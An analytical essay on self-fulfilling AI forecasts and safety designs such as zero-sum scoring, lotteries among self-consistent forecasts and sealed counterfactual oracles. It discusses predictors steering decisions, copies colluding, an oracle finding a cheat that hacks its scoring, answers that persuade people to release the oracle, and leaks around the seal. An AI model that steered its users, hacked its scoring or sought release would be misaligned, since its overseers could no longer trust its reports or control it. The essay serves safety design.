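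The first experiment compared three ways of training. One used the ordinary score. Another scored the model against an exact copy of itself and treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. The third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model and score them against each other.

The model trained with the ordinary score became the most accurate of the three about the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving when that accuracy began to fall. With either kind of competition, both accuracy and results kept rising, and the advantage over ordinary scoring was statistically significant. Hudson attributes the fall in accuracy to a feedback loop in which the model gains more by keeping the decision-maker away from an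 action when its forecast for that action is worse, so training makes the forecast worse still.

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition against an exact copy reduced steering about as well as removing the reward for it, which resembles training on historical records. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than either, but only its advantage over removing the reward was statistically significant. Hudson first guessed that dropout led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions, but later suggested instead that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate model an incentive to get the disputed action chosen.

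The findings barely changed with a different scoring rule, more than two predictors, averaged forecasts or a model pretrained on historical data. But the simulated decision-maker favoured better-looking actions without ruling any out, while the theorem mainly covers someone who always takes the best-looking one. In one check, the decision-maker ruled out the worse-looking half of the actions, and the results were similar. None of this involved real decisions, and Hudson names tests on real-world data as a next step.

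### Unequal and identical predictors

The assumption that every predictor has the true probabilities is a strong one. Suppose one predictor has the correct figures, 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B, while a poorly informed rival reports 0.45 and 0.5. If the better predictor is honest, the founder takes plan A, and the predictor gains 0.05 nats. If it instead reports 0.01 for A, the highest forecasts she sees are 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B, so she takes plan B, and the better predictor gains 0.49 nats. Averaging the forecasts wouldn't help, because B's average would still be higher. The better predictor again benefits from steering her choice, this time towards the plan for which its rival's forecast is least accurate.

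Using two copies of one model makes their knowledge more equal, and the slightly different forecasts in the dropout experiment didn't produce dishonesty. But if the copies always give the same forecasts, each scores zero whatever those forecasts are. The proof relies on a predictor being able to gain by correcting its rival, and a model that expects its copy to make the same correction has nothing to gain. Training against a fixed copy rules out that reasoning only if the model keeps treating its rival as fixed after training.

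The copies' combined score is always zero, so colluding can neither raise nor lower it. Two copies that favoured plan B for a reason unrelated to the score could both report 0.01 for A without losing any points. Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to steer that comes from the score, but not any other preference. A third predictor from a different developer could expose them and raise its own score by doing so, but its knowledge would probably differ from theirs, which brings back the earlier problem. I don't see a way to remove both risks at once. Finding out how much difference in knowledge the method can tolerate seems more promising.

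### Unlisted actions and other readers

If an action is vague, a forecast can influence how somebody carries it out. Hudson gives the example of a diner who lists nearby restaurants but not the dishes. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal at one of them might lead her to order something cheap there, and the forecast could come true. Plan A has the same weakness if it doesn't specify prices and hiring. A pessimistic forecast could make the founder hire fewer salespeople, so plan A might have several self-consistent forecasts. A predictor would then be choosing among them again.

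She can describe the plans in more detail, but the list soon gets long. Hudson shows that instead of comparing every pair, she can split the list in half, ask what would happen if she ended up choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for a thousand plans. She can also use just one comparison if she first asks a predictor which plan she will end up choosing, then compares that plan with all the others as a group. The predictor that answers the first question must be scored separately, outside the zero-sum contest.

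Neither method finds a plan that nobody has described. If licensing the product to a larger company would succeed with probability 0.8, honest forecasts for A and B won't reveal it. Whoever writes the list of plans has some control over the outcome, and if the founder asks an AI model to write it, a model is again making part of the choice.

Conditional forecasts are also not enough when other people's reactions matter. If the investors learn the forecast for plan A, the company's success depends on their response as well as the founder's decision, and each plan has its own reaction function. In a bank run, the list of forecasts would need an entry for every combination of depositors' decisions, and no single person could choose among those combinations.

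The founder can get round this by treating the announcement itself as her action. The 101 questions about the startup in the previous design are conditional forecasts, one for each number she could announce. But if she keeps the answers private and takes the action with the best outcome, she will announce 1.00 rather than 0.90, because that gives the company a 95 per cent chance. Her investors will then put in their money believing the outcome is certain when it isn't. Requiring a forecast to be self-consistent protects the people who hear it, and they lose that protection when she is free to choose any announcement.

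## Chance chooses among the self-consistent forecasts

A lottery takes the choice among self-consistent forecasts away from both the founder and the model. The program still finds 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90, but a random number from outside the system determines which one it announces. The announced forecast is still correct after the founder's investors react to it.

A random draw doesn't depend on anyone's stake in the company, and nobody has to define harm or decide whose interests count. Outsiders can check the draw if the program publishes a numbered list of the forecasts, waits for a result it doesn't control, such as the next national lottery, and announces the matching entry. An even draw also limits the damage from a bad selector. A model that chose forecasts to make the company fail would announce 0.10 every time, while an even draw would announce it one time in three.

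Nobody seems to have worked out a design for an AI predictor that chooses among self-consistent forecasts by lottery. Bengio and colleagues don't include a lottery in their list of acceptable selection criteria, although a published draw would be explicit and easy to audit. A commenter on *Predictors as Agents*, an Alignment Forum post, asks why a fixed point couldn't be selected "arbitrarily", but the discussion then turns to training methods and nobody specifies a draw.

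### Choosing the weights

Picking a forecast at random leaves open how likely each one should be. The table applies four lotteries to the startup curve. The curve comes from Heitzig, who doesn't specify a lottery, so the figures are this reference's own calculations.

| Lottery | Chance of announcing 0.10 | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw over 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 | 33% | 0.60 |
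| Even draw over the stable forecasts, 0.10 and 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Random starting announcement, then re-forecasting until it settles | 80% | 0.26 |
| Even draw over every whole percentage that matches the model's rounded answer | 7% | 0.80 |

Starting from a random announcement usually leads to a forecast of 0.10, though it may look the most neutral option because it doesn't even need a list. Four fifths of the possible starting points lie below 0.8, and from all of them the forecast falls to 0.10. The founder would do better with no forecast, which leaves her with a chance of 0.4.

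The figure of 0.80 comes from rounding to whole percentages, which gives the optimistic futures fourteen matching announcements and the pessimistic one only one. Finer rounding doesn't fix this. With rounding to tenths of a percentage point, twelve announcements match and the average is still 0.78. The number of matches depends on how closely the curve follows the diagonal near each fixed point, which is a poor reason to favour one future over another.

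Somebody could merge entries that are nearly the same, but would have to decide how similar they must be. If 0.80 and 0.90 count as one optimistic future, with half the tickets between them, the average falls to about 0.48. More detailed forecasts make the problem worse. Suppose the forecasts also name the city where the company ends up, and it could succeed in any of nine cities but fail in only one. An even draw would then favour success nine to one because somebody had divided success into more entries.

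Sometimes the self-consistent forecasts form a continuous range, so there are no separate forecasts to count. Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. Any announced probability of moving right comes true if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. Drawing evenly from those probabilities gives an average chance of moving right of 0.50. Drawing evenly from the odds of moving right, which run from 1/3 to 3, gives 0.59, and drawing evenly from the odds of moving left gives 0.41. Someone therefore has to choose a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the range gets. Any rule that treats left and right alike will average 0.50 here, but the startup example has no such symmetry.

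The rules also need to forbid a second draw. If the three forecasts were equally likely and the founder could reject a 0.10 and draw once more, her average chance would rise from 0.60 to 0.77.

### A model's own sampling

Many models generate answers by sampling, so they already contain a kind of lottery. However, its weights come from training.

*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that training would push those weights towards whichever forecast scored best. The post's hypothetical example is a model that predicts the video feed from an AI lab whose staff read the predictions. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him, so he checks what the model predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace and she does support him. According to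 the post, the model would output whichever prediction was easier to get right, so a system trained only to predict would end up steering people.

The author later retracted this argument. Suppose the model produces prediction A 70 per cent of the time and prediction B 30 per cent, and each comes true when it appears. The results then contain A and B in the same proportions, so the model already matches them. If it predicts the details of B well and those of A badly, training will improve how it predicts the details of A rather than shift weight towards B. The author concluded that the split would reflect the model's learning bias, with simpler predictions getting more weight.

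The retraction seems right for training that gradually adjusts a model towards observed results. In one commenter's example under the post, the answer starts at 0.5, moves 1 per cent of the way towards the currently correct answer each round, and ends up close to 1, even though another stable answer would have scored better. But the original argument still applies to some training methods. As another commenter points out, trying many random settings of the model and keeping the best performer would favour forecasts that score well.

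Even without that pressure, a 70:30 split is not neutral. It favours A for reasons that nobody chose and that may be hard to find. An auditor would need about fifty independent draws to have a good chance of telling it from an even split, but Alice and Bob's quarrel provides only one. With an outside draw, the auditor can read the weights in the published rules.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, deliberately randomize to obtain stability. In their method, a learner repeatedly deploys a model, observes how people respond and updates the model. At the end, it picks one of the models from the whole run, each with equal probability, instead of keeping the last one. This mixture is approximately stable if no other model would do much better on the data the mixture produces. They prove that this holds when the learning method has low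 regret, meaning that over the run it did almost as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. The proof makes no assumption about how people react, so it covers reactions that change abruptly at a threshold.

A mixture can help in the hospital example, where no single forecast is self-consistent. If the hospital announces a readmission risk of 29.9 per cent to half its patients and 30 per cent to the other half, the average risk is 30 per cent, and no single announcement would fit the results noticeably better. But every patient hears a number that is wrong by about ten points, because patients respond to the forecast they get, not to the mixture. Training also determines the weights in the mixture, since each model's weight depends on how much of the run the learner spent near it.

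### Coordinating on a random signal

Choosing a self-consistent forecast is closely related to choosing an equilibrium in a game. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which one player announces a probability p and another a probability q. Both are scored with a proper scoring rule, p against q and q against the probability that would result from announcing p. The players are in equilibrium exactly when p is self-consistent and q equals p. Game theorists have long known that a public random signal can help people settle on one of several equilibria.

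Suppose two investors each want to back a startup only if the other does. They agree to toss a coin, invest if it lands heads and stay away if it lands tails. After heads, each expects the other to invest, so each does best by investing, even though the coin carries no information about the startup. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which people act on signals and nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from the plan.

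*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives conditions under which play must take this form. The players must share a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. It must also be common knowledge that each player maximises expected utility given their own information. These conditions don't guarantee that investors will follow a particular coin. If everyone expects everyone else to ignore it and stay away, ignoring it is also an equilibrium.

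*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* applies the same idea to idealised predictors that answer questions about programs that can consult them. A random draw selects the predictor, and each answer must be correct given that the draw produced it. The post proves that if two distributions meet this condition, so does any weighted mixture of them. Self-consistency therefore doesn't determine the weights. For the startup, a lottery over the three fixed points is consistent whether it announces 0.10 one time in three or 99 times in 100.

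Economists call a random signal of this kind a sunspot, an event that affects the economy only because people coordinate their expectations on it. Cass and Shell, in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), showed that sunspots can't affect outcomes in a standard static economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every contingency. They also showed that sunspots can affect outcomes in an economy of overlapping generations, where people can trade only during their own lifetimes and so can't insure against a sunspot that appears before they are born.

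In standard models with risk-averse people, letting outcomes depend on sunspots is also wasteful, because some alternative that ignores them would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The startup lottery could create a similar risk. An existing investor's shares would rise in value after a draw of 0.90 and collapse after one of 0.10, even though the company's accounts were the same in both cases.

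### Would anyone believe the forecast?

Investors may react to a forecast because they expect other investors to react and because they take the number as evidence about the company. A public draw can preserve the first reason but weakens the second. Investors who know that the program drew 0.90 from a list that also contained 0.10 can no longer infer that an expert predictor examined the company and singled out 0.90.

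The program therefore needs a new reaction curve, estimated assuming everyone knows about the draw. As a rough illustration, suppose half the reaction disappears, so that the chance of success lies midway between g(p) and the no-information baseline of 0.4. Announcing 0.90 would then produce a chance of only 0.65. The new curve has a single fixed point, at about 0.32, so there would be only one forecast to draw from. Strictly speaking, losing even 2 per cent of the reaction removes both optimistic forecasts from the list, although announcing 0.90 would still miss by only one percentage point.

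Investors might instead ignore the drawn number and conclude only that the chance lies between 0.10 and 0.90. The company's chance of success would then be the same whichever number came up, so at most one of the three forecasts could be correct.

Keeping the draw secret might preserve the original reaction, but it would prevent outsiders from checking the draw and encourage investors to read too much into the number. An open lottery should work better where people react to a forecast mainly because they expect others to react. In a bank run, for example, depositors may care less about what they learn about the bank from a forecast than about whether other depositors will act on it.

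### Screening out disasters

If the program draws evenly from k forecasts and one of them is a disaster, it announces the disaster one time in k. In the newspaper example, where the self-consistent probabilities of a bank run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, one draw in three makes a run 90 per cent likely. The risk grows with the number of questions. A service that answered twenty unrelated questions, each with one disaster among ten forecasts, would have an 88 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster.

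The obvious remedy is to remove harmful forecasts before the draw, using something like the guardrail. This still relies on human judgement, because Bengio and colleagues call the choice of which events count as harmful a normative decision that people should make. That decision can also matter more than the draw. With the guardrail settings used earlier, protecting the pension fund removes the 0.90 forecast, and an even draw over the remaining two gives the company an average survival chance of 0.45. Counting the company's failure as the harm removes the 0.10 forecast instead, and the average rises to 0.85.

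If the guardrail runs after the draw instead, the founder sometimes gets no forecast. The averages are then 0.43 if the guardrail protects the pension fund and 0.70 if it protects the company.

A lottery makes most sense for choosing among the futures that remain after people have ruled out those they object to. They might agree to rule out 0.10 but have no agreed reason to prefer 0.80 or 0.90. Tossing a coin between those two would leave the founder five percentage points worse off on average than if she picked 0.90 herself.

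## The forecast is committed before anyone can react

A forecast has to be self-consistent only if people read it before the event. If the predictor instead forecasts what would happen with nobody reading its answer, it doesn't have to account for how people react to the forecast. The startup then has one correct forecast, the no-information baseline of 0.4, and nobody has to choose between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

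Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a design called the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The founder asks her question, the predictor answers, and the system shuts the predictor down. A random draw then decides whether the founder reads the answer. Usually she does, and the predictor gets no reward. Occasionally nobody reads it, and a program scores it once the company has succeeded or failed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same arrangement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. Otherwise, a machine scores the answer and nobody reads it.

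### Why only one answer earns the best score

The predictor's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here E is the event that the program seals the answer, and I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity in question, o is the predictor's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Answers that people read get no reward, so the expected reward is the chance of sealing multiplied by the expected score in the sealed cases. In those cases o can't affect F, because nobody has seen o. Proper scoring rules need this condition, and with it met, the best answer is the expected value of F given that the program seals the answer.

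For the startup, with the logarithmic score and a chance ε of sealing, the expected reward is

ε × [0.4 ln o + 0.6 ln(1 − o)]

This reward has a single peak, at o = 0.4, where the expected loss in a sealed case is 0.67 nats. The expected loss is 0.98 nats for an answer of 0.1, 1.05 for 0.8 and 1.42 for 0.9. Sealing cases less often scales down the whole reward but doesn't move the peak.

The argument doesn't depend on the predictor being honest. A predictor that only maximizes its score gives the same answer as an honest one, so this design removes the incentive that made self-fulfilling forecasts worrying. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the predictor is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, earning it the highest possible reward. Sealing the answer removes this incentive too, because the predictor's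 reward is already fixed at zero if people read the answer, and an unread answer persuades nobody. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the predictor's reward.

For this to work in practice, the predictor must not be able to manipulate the program that marks the answers, and its only goal must be a good score on the current question. Somebody must also be able to check the outcome after a sealed answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment when they can't see the forecast. Similarly, the founder has to go on running her company after a sealed answer.

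Training is slow because the predictor learns only from sealed answers. If the program seals one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield about a hundred training examples, and each example about a startup may take years to arrive.

In the paper's small test, a neural network forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and a published forecast pushes profits up. The actual profit is 70 per cent of what the company would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on sealed answers but not on published ones, which is an expected drawback of the design. The test doesn't show much of the design's benefit, because each company has only one self-consistent forecast anyway (10.5 for the company that would have made 6).

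### Armstrong's simulation of four designs

Armstrong later built a simulation in which the choice between fixed points does arise. In each round an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the world produces a number y that depends on x. The loss is the squared difference between them. The average value of y equals x at two points, −2 and 4. The random variation in y is much larger around 4, so the expected loss is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Repeated re-forecasting moves x towards 4 and away from −2.

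Armstrong also set the loss to zero in a tiny region around 2.5 to represent cheating, where an answer hacks the scoring system or tricks the people running it. The lowest loss without cheating is 0.25, at −2.5, which is close to a fixed point but isn't one.

| Design | Method | Final answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Averages all past outcomes and ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
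| Low-bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1, and keeps the best | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages outcomes from sealed rounds only | 1 | 0 on sealed rounds, leaving out random variation |

The deluded oracle did worst, although it only aimed to match the outcomes it observed. In most runs it settled at the fixed point with the higher loss, and in the others it got stuck at the edge of its range. Its losses were lower early on, before it had finished learning. The two designs that kept whichever answer scored best did take their own influence into account. This method found the cheat when there were 101 options. With 11 options it was fairly harmless, though in about half the runs the best-scoring answer, −3, wasn't a fixed point.

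The counterfactual oracle learned from about one round in ten. In those rounds the program replaced the oracle's answer with 0, which makes the average outcome 1, and the oracle soon settled on answering 1. Cheating couldn't help it, because the cheat works only if the answer 2.5 is published. But if people read an answer of 1, the average outcome rises to 2. The expected loss on a published answer, including random variation, is then 2, which is worse than at the fixed point of −2 and much better than at 4.

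Armstrong drew the curve and placed the cheat by hand, so the simulation can't show how often real systems would find a cheat like it. It does show that an oracle can end up at a bad self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one, and that sealing prevents this by changing the question the oracle answers.

### Asking about a deleted answer

Hiding real answers takes time and loses information, so a less demanding approach is to ask the predictor to imagine that its answer will have no effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 outline of the Scientist AI, recommends such questions, for example how likely an event would be if the system's output were immediately deleted. It recommends them because each question must have only one valid probability. If several were equally correct, the system could choose among them to serve a hidden goal without losing accuracy.

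The outline also warns against impossible premises. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so if A is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero. Any answer is then as valid as any other, and the system is again free to choose among them. A premise about deletion must therefore be possible given the system's training data. The outline also suggests running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the answer would cause harm, without letting that copy change the answer.

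Fornasiere and colleagues also draw on the work on oracles. But like Bengio and colleagues, they ask what would happen if each possible answer were given, rather than what would happen if the answer were deleted. This lets the forecast account for the reader's reaction, but it brings back the choice among self-consistent answers.

Heitzig gives a reason for abandoning the deletion question. Anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and knew it when asking. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

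In the startup case, the sealed answer is a 0.40 chance of success. When the founder shows it to her investors, the chance falls to 0.31. The forecast was correct for a company whose investors hadn't seen it, but it no longer applies to hers, and she would have done better to keep it to herself.

She might then ask how likely success is, now that investors have seen 0.40, if nobody reads the new answer. The correct answer is 0.31, and it stays correct until she publishes it. If she keeps publishing and asking again, the answers move towards 0.1, as in ordinary re-forecasting. The predictor answers every question correctly and never chooses between self-consistent forecasts, but the company still ends up at the worst of them because of the baseline and the founder's habit of asking again.

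This slide assumes that investors treat the sealed forecast like any other forecast. If they understood that 0.40 described a world without the forecast, they could try to correct for the effect of publishing it, but they would need to know the reaction function. Anyone who knew it would find three self-consistent answers, so sealing the forecast would have moved the problem from the predictor to the investors.

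Sometimes, though, the world without the forecast is the one the reader needs to know about. The hospital with the 30 per cent threshold has no self-consistent forecast of readmission, but the sealed forecast is simply 40 per cent, the patient's risk if nobody steps in. The hospital reads it, arranges care and cuts the risk to 20 per cent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to defeat themselves. (Its own version of the design never hides a real answer, because the erasure happens only in the model that the system uses for planning.)

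Heitzig's objection is therefore strongest when readers, like the investors, treat the number as a forecast of what will happen next. It is weak when they treat the number as a warning about what will happen if they do nothing, or when they barely react to it.

### How self-fulfilling answers leak back in

The content of a sealed answer has to stay secret, and Rubi and Johannes point out that people will be tempted to get around the seal. Someone who needs an answer and doesn't get one will probably ask again in different words. If the founder does this and publishes the second answer, the program will score the first answer against what happens to a company whose investors have read much the same forecast.

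Suppose she always asks again until she gets an answer, and the predictor always gives the same one. The condition for a correct sealed answer is then g(p) = p, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all correct answers again. If half the sealed questions leak in this way, there is still only one correct answer, but it falls from 0.40 to about 0.32. For this curve, the two optimistic answers return only when about 99 per cent of sealed questions leak. With a sharper reaction to the forecast, as in a bank run, they would return with fewer leaks.

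Armstrong and O'Rourke warned about the same problem with two oracles. If the program seals the first oracle's answer and people then ask a second one the same question, the first may anticipate this. Its best answer is then the expected outcome given that its own answer is sealed, but people wanted the expected outcome given that both answers are sealed. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that nobody should ask another oracle the same question after an answer is sealed.

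A ban on repeating questions would help, but it would be hard to enforce. The founder could instead ask how many people the company will employ in five years, or whether it will need a larger office. Either answer would reveal much about the company's chance of success. Rubi and Johannes describe this as a general problem, in which information about a hidden answer can reach the world through logical connections between questions.

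Other people's predictors are even harder to control. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as though nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If two such oracles made forecasts about the startup, each answer would have to equal g of the other. Since the startup curve always rises, both would have to give the same self-consistent forecast. The pair would then behave like a single oracle whose answers everybody reads, even though each company had followed the design correctly.

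Rubi and Johannes write that only fixed points can be in equilibrium here. That is true of the startup, but it can fail when a forecast is self-defeating. Suppose two oracles forecast the patient's readmission risk, one at 40 per cent and the other at 20. The first is right if the hospital reads only the second, because a forecast of 20 per cent prompts no action and the risk stays at 40. The second is right if the hospital reads only the first, because a forecast of 40 per cent prompts care and the risk falls to 20. Each answer is correct given the other, even though neither is self-consistent. Nothing determines which oracle gives which answer, so a question that had no self-consistent forecast now has two possible pairs of answers.

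If there were several oracles and each assumed that it didn't exist, each would still expect people to consult the others. Rubi and Johannes argue that n such oracles end up n steps into the process of re-forecasting. For the startup, one oracle would answer 0.40, two would answer 0.31, and five would answer 0.14. Even a single oracle might reason that people with an important question and no oracle would build one, which would then face the same question.

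They see two ways to avoid this. One is to have the oracle imagine a world in which oracles are impossible. That blocks the leak, but nobody knows how to train an oracle to do it, since no real question is ever settled in such a world. The answers would also be less useful the more that world differed from ours. The other is to have the oracle imagine that a much simpler predictor with fixed answers has replaced it. If the simple predictor always announced 0.50, the oracle's forecast for the startup would be g(0.50), or about 0.42. If it always announced 0.95, the forecast would be about 0.93. Each substitute leaves only one correct forecast, but whoever specifies the substitute strongly influences what that forecast is.

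Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor, and they too leave open whether it still holds when several interact.

### Announcing an outcome and standing behind it

An institution with enough power can commit to a forecast openly by announcing one outcome and promising to bring it about if people's reactions don't. Central banks do this with forward guidance, telling the public where interest rates are likely to go.

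In 2012 four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano, distinguished two forms of guidance a central bank can give. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response to it. Odyssean guidance binds the bank to a future action, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The binding matters because a bank that promises low rates to encourage spending during a slump might want to raise them as soon as the economy recovers.

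People can respond to the same statement in opposite ways, depending on whether they take it as a forecast or a promise. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that economic conditions would probably justify exceptionally low interest rates until at least the middle of 2013. A family that took this as a forecast of two more weak years had a reason to save, while one that took it as a promise of cheap borrowing had a reason to spend.

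An Odyssean commitment changes the reaction function. Suppose a state development bank promises to put in whatever money is needed to keep the startup's chance of success at 0.85 or better. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8 would no longer come true, because the bank would raise the chance to 0.85. Only 0.9 would still be self-consistent, and the bank would pay nothing because investors would supply enough money on their own. A guarantee of only 0.75 would be too low, because 0.8 and 0.9 would both remain self-consistent and 0.75 would become so too, with the bank paying to keep the chance there.

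The European Central Bank's 2012 pledge seems to have worked in much this way. Investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, so they demanded higher interest to lend to them. This made the countries' debts harder to bear, which gave investors more reason to worry. In late July, the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, roughly the annual return investors demanded, rose above 7.5 per cent, while Italy's was about 6.5 per cent.

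On 26 July the bank's president, Mario Draghi, said that within its mandate it would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "And believe me, it will be enough." The second statement is a forecast that depends on the promise in the first. In September the bank specified that it would buy the short-term bonds of a country in difficulty, with no limit fixed in advance, provided the country accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. By the end of the year the bank had bought no bonds under the scheme, and ten-year yields had fallen to about 5.3 per cent in Spain and 4.5 per cent in Italy.

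Other things changed that summer, including European leaders' plans for a banking union, so the pledge can't account for the whole fall. In 2014, Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza used market movements around the announcements to estimate their effect. They found that the announcements had lowered two-year yields in Spain and Italy by about two percentage points and left those in Germany and France unchanged. Economists still disagree about how much of the crisis was self-fulfilling and how much reflected weak public finances. If weak public finances were the main cause, the pledge was closer to a subsidy than to a choice between two self-fulfilling outcomes.

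An announcement is a policy rather than a forecast if the announcer would respond to a gap between the number and events by changing events. If the startup is heading for 0.5 after an announcement of 0.9, a forecaster revises the number, while the development bank sends money. Both may word the announcement identically, so telling them apart depends on what the announcer has the means and the obligation to do if the number starts to look wrong.

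By that test, an AI predictor can't avoid choosing by making an open commitment. A predictor that could make up the shortfall in the startup's funding would be acting on the world, which its designers want to prevent. People can still use its forecasts to judge whether a promise would be large enough, but an institution has to pick the outcome, pay for it if necessary and answer for the choice. The European Central Bank had to defend its bond-buying scheme in court against German opponents who argued that it exceeded the bank's powers. In 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that it didn't.

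## Whether the choice really leaves the model

All these designs take the final choice away from the model but still rely on its estimates. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor chooses nothing if each question it receives has one correct answer and its training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers. A sceptic can reply that the model may still give a wrong answer, and that wrong estimates can change the options people choose from.

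### Estimates that events never test

The founder's list depends on all 101 of the model's estimates, but events test only the estimate for the number the program announces. On the startup curve, a tiny error in the untested estimates can change the list. Between announcements of 0.8 and 0.9, the real chance of success is higher than the announced one by at most about 0.0046. If the model understated the chance by 0.005 in that range and answered every other question correctly, its estimates there would fall below the announced chance instead of above it.

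| Announced | Real chance | Model's estimate | Estimate minus announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0.7950 | −0.0050 |
| 0.82 | 0.8228 | 0.8178 | −0.0022 |
| 0.85 | 0.8546 | 0.8496 | −0.0004 |
| 0.88 | 0.8832 | 0.8782 | −0.0018 |
| 0.90 | 0.9000 | 0.8950 | −0.0050 |

For every announcement above 0.10, the estimated probability of success is now lower than the announced one, so both optimistic forecasts disappear and the founder's list contains only 0.10. The program announces 0.10, and the company succeeds with probability 0.10, so the only estimate tested against the outcome was exactly right. Yet the founder's best available chance of success has fallen from 0.90 to 0.10.

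This can happen without the model having a motive. If its estimate for every announcement were half a percentage point too low, the list would contain only 0.09, and the real chance after announcing it would be 0.095. An auditor would have to announce 0.85 for about 40,000 similar startups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-point error in the estimate for that announcement, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

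Removing the pessimistic forecast would take an error about twenty times as large as the one that removes the optimistic forecasts. When the program announces 0.41, the real chance is 9.2 points lower, so the model would have to overstate that chance by more than 9.2 points to close the gap.

The program can protect the list by accepting near-solutions. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it keeps every announcement that lies within a point of the model's estimate. Even if the model is half a point too pessimistic throughout, the list then contains 8 to 10 per cent and 78 to 91 per cent. The program could show the closest match from each group, 9 and 85 per cent. If the founder picked 85, her company would succeed with probability 0.855, slightly worse than the 0.9 that a correct list would have offered. (Comparing rounded whole percentages has a similar effect, because rounding forgives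 errors of up to half a point.)

With a one-point tolerance, the model's error must be about 1.5 points instead of 0.5 to hide the optimistic group. The larger error is also easier to detect, requiring data on about 4,500 startups instead of 40,000. But a listed number can be wrong by the tolerance plus the model's own error. At a tolerance of 9.2 points, every number from 0 to 100 per cent qualifies, so the founder can announce any number she likes.

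Asking several models would help too, and it makes sense to list every forecast that any of them supports. If a forecast doesn't belong on the list, people can find that out when somebody picks it, but they have no such chance to test a forecast that was left off. The models may still all miss the same forecasts if they learned from the same records.

A lottery has the same weakness because it draws from the same list. Conditional forecasts have a similar weakness, since nobody tests the forecast for a rejected plan. Joint scoring rules guarantee honesty only about the plan that the founder adopts. A sealed forecast is safer in this respect because it is a single estimate, which the sealed cases test directly.

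### What scoring rules reward

A model might also misstate its estimates because doing so improves its score. Oesterheld and colleagues studied a forecaster that knows the reaction function and maximises its expected score under a proper scoring rule. They found that the forecast with the highest expected score is usually not self-consistent, even when a self-consistent forecast exists.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p when the event really has probability p. For a smooth reaction, the best announcement between 0 and 1 must satisfy

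p − g(p) = g′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, g′(p) is the slope of the reaction, G′(p) measures how much the forecaster gains when the event becomes more likely, and G″(p) measures how heavily the rule penalises misreporting. The error is zero only if the reaction or G is flat at p. Under the usual symmetric rules, G is flat only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability of either happening is zero.

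The problem can arise even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Suppose that announcing p makes the event's probability g(p) = 0.8 + 0.25(p − 0.8), so that 0.8 is the only self-consistent forecast. Under squared error, announcing 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.160. Announcing 0.95 raises the event's probability to only 0.8375, so the forecast is off by about 11 percentage points, but the expected loss falls to 0.149 because the event has become more predictable.

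In the startup case, a forecaster graded with the logarithmic score would announce about 0.975, and the company would succeed with probability 0.944. The forecaster's expected loss would be 0.232 nats, compared with 0.325 for announcing 0.9. The score also breaks the tie between 0.1 and 0.9 in favor of optimism, because the best pessimistic announcement, about 0.02, has an expected loss of 0.255.

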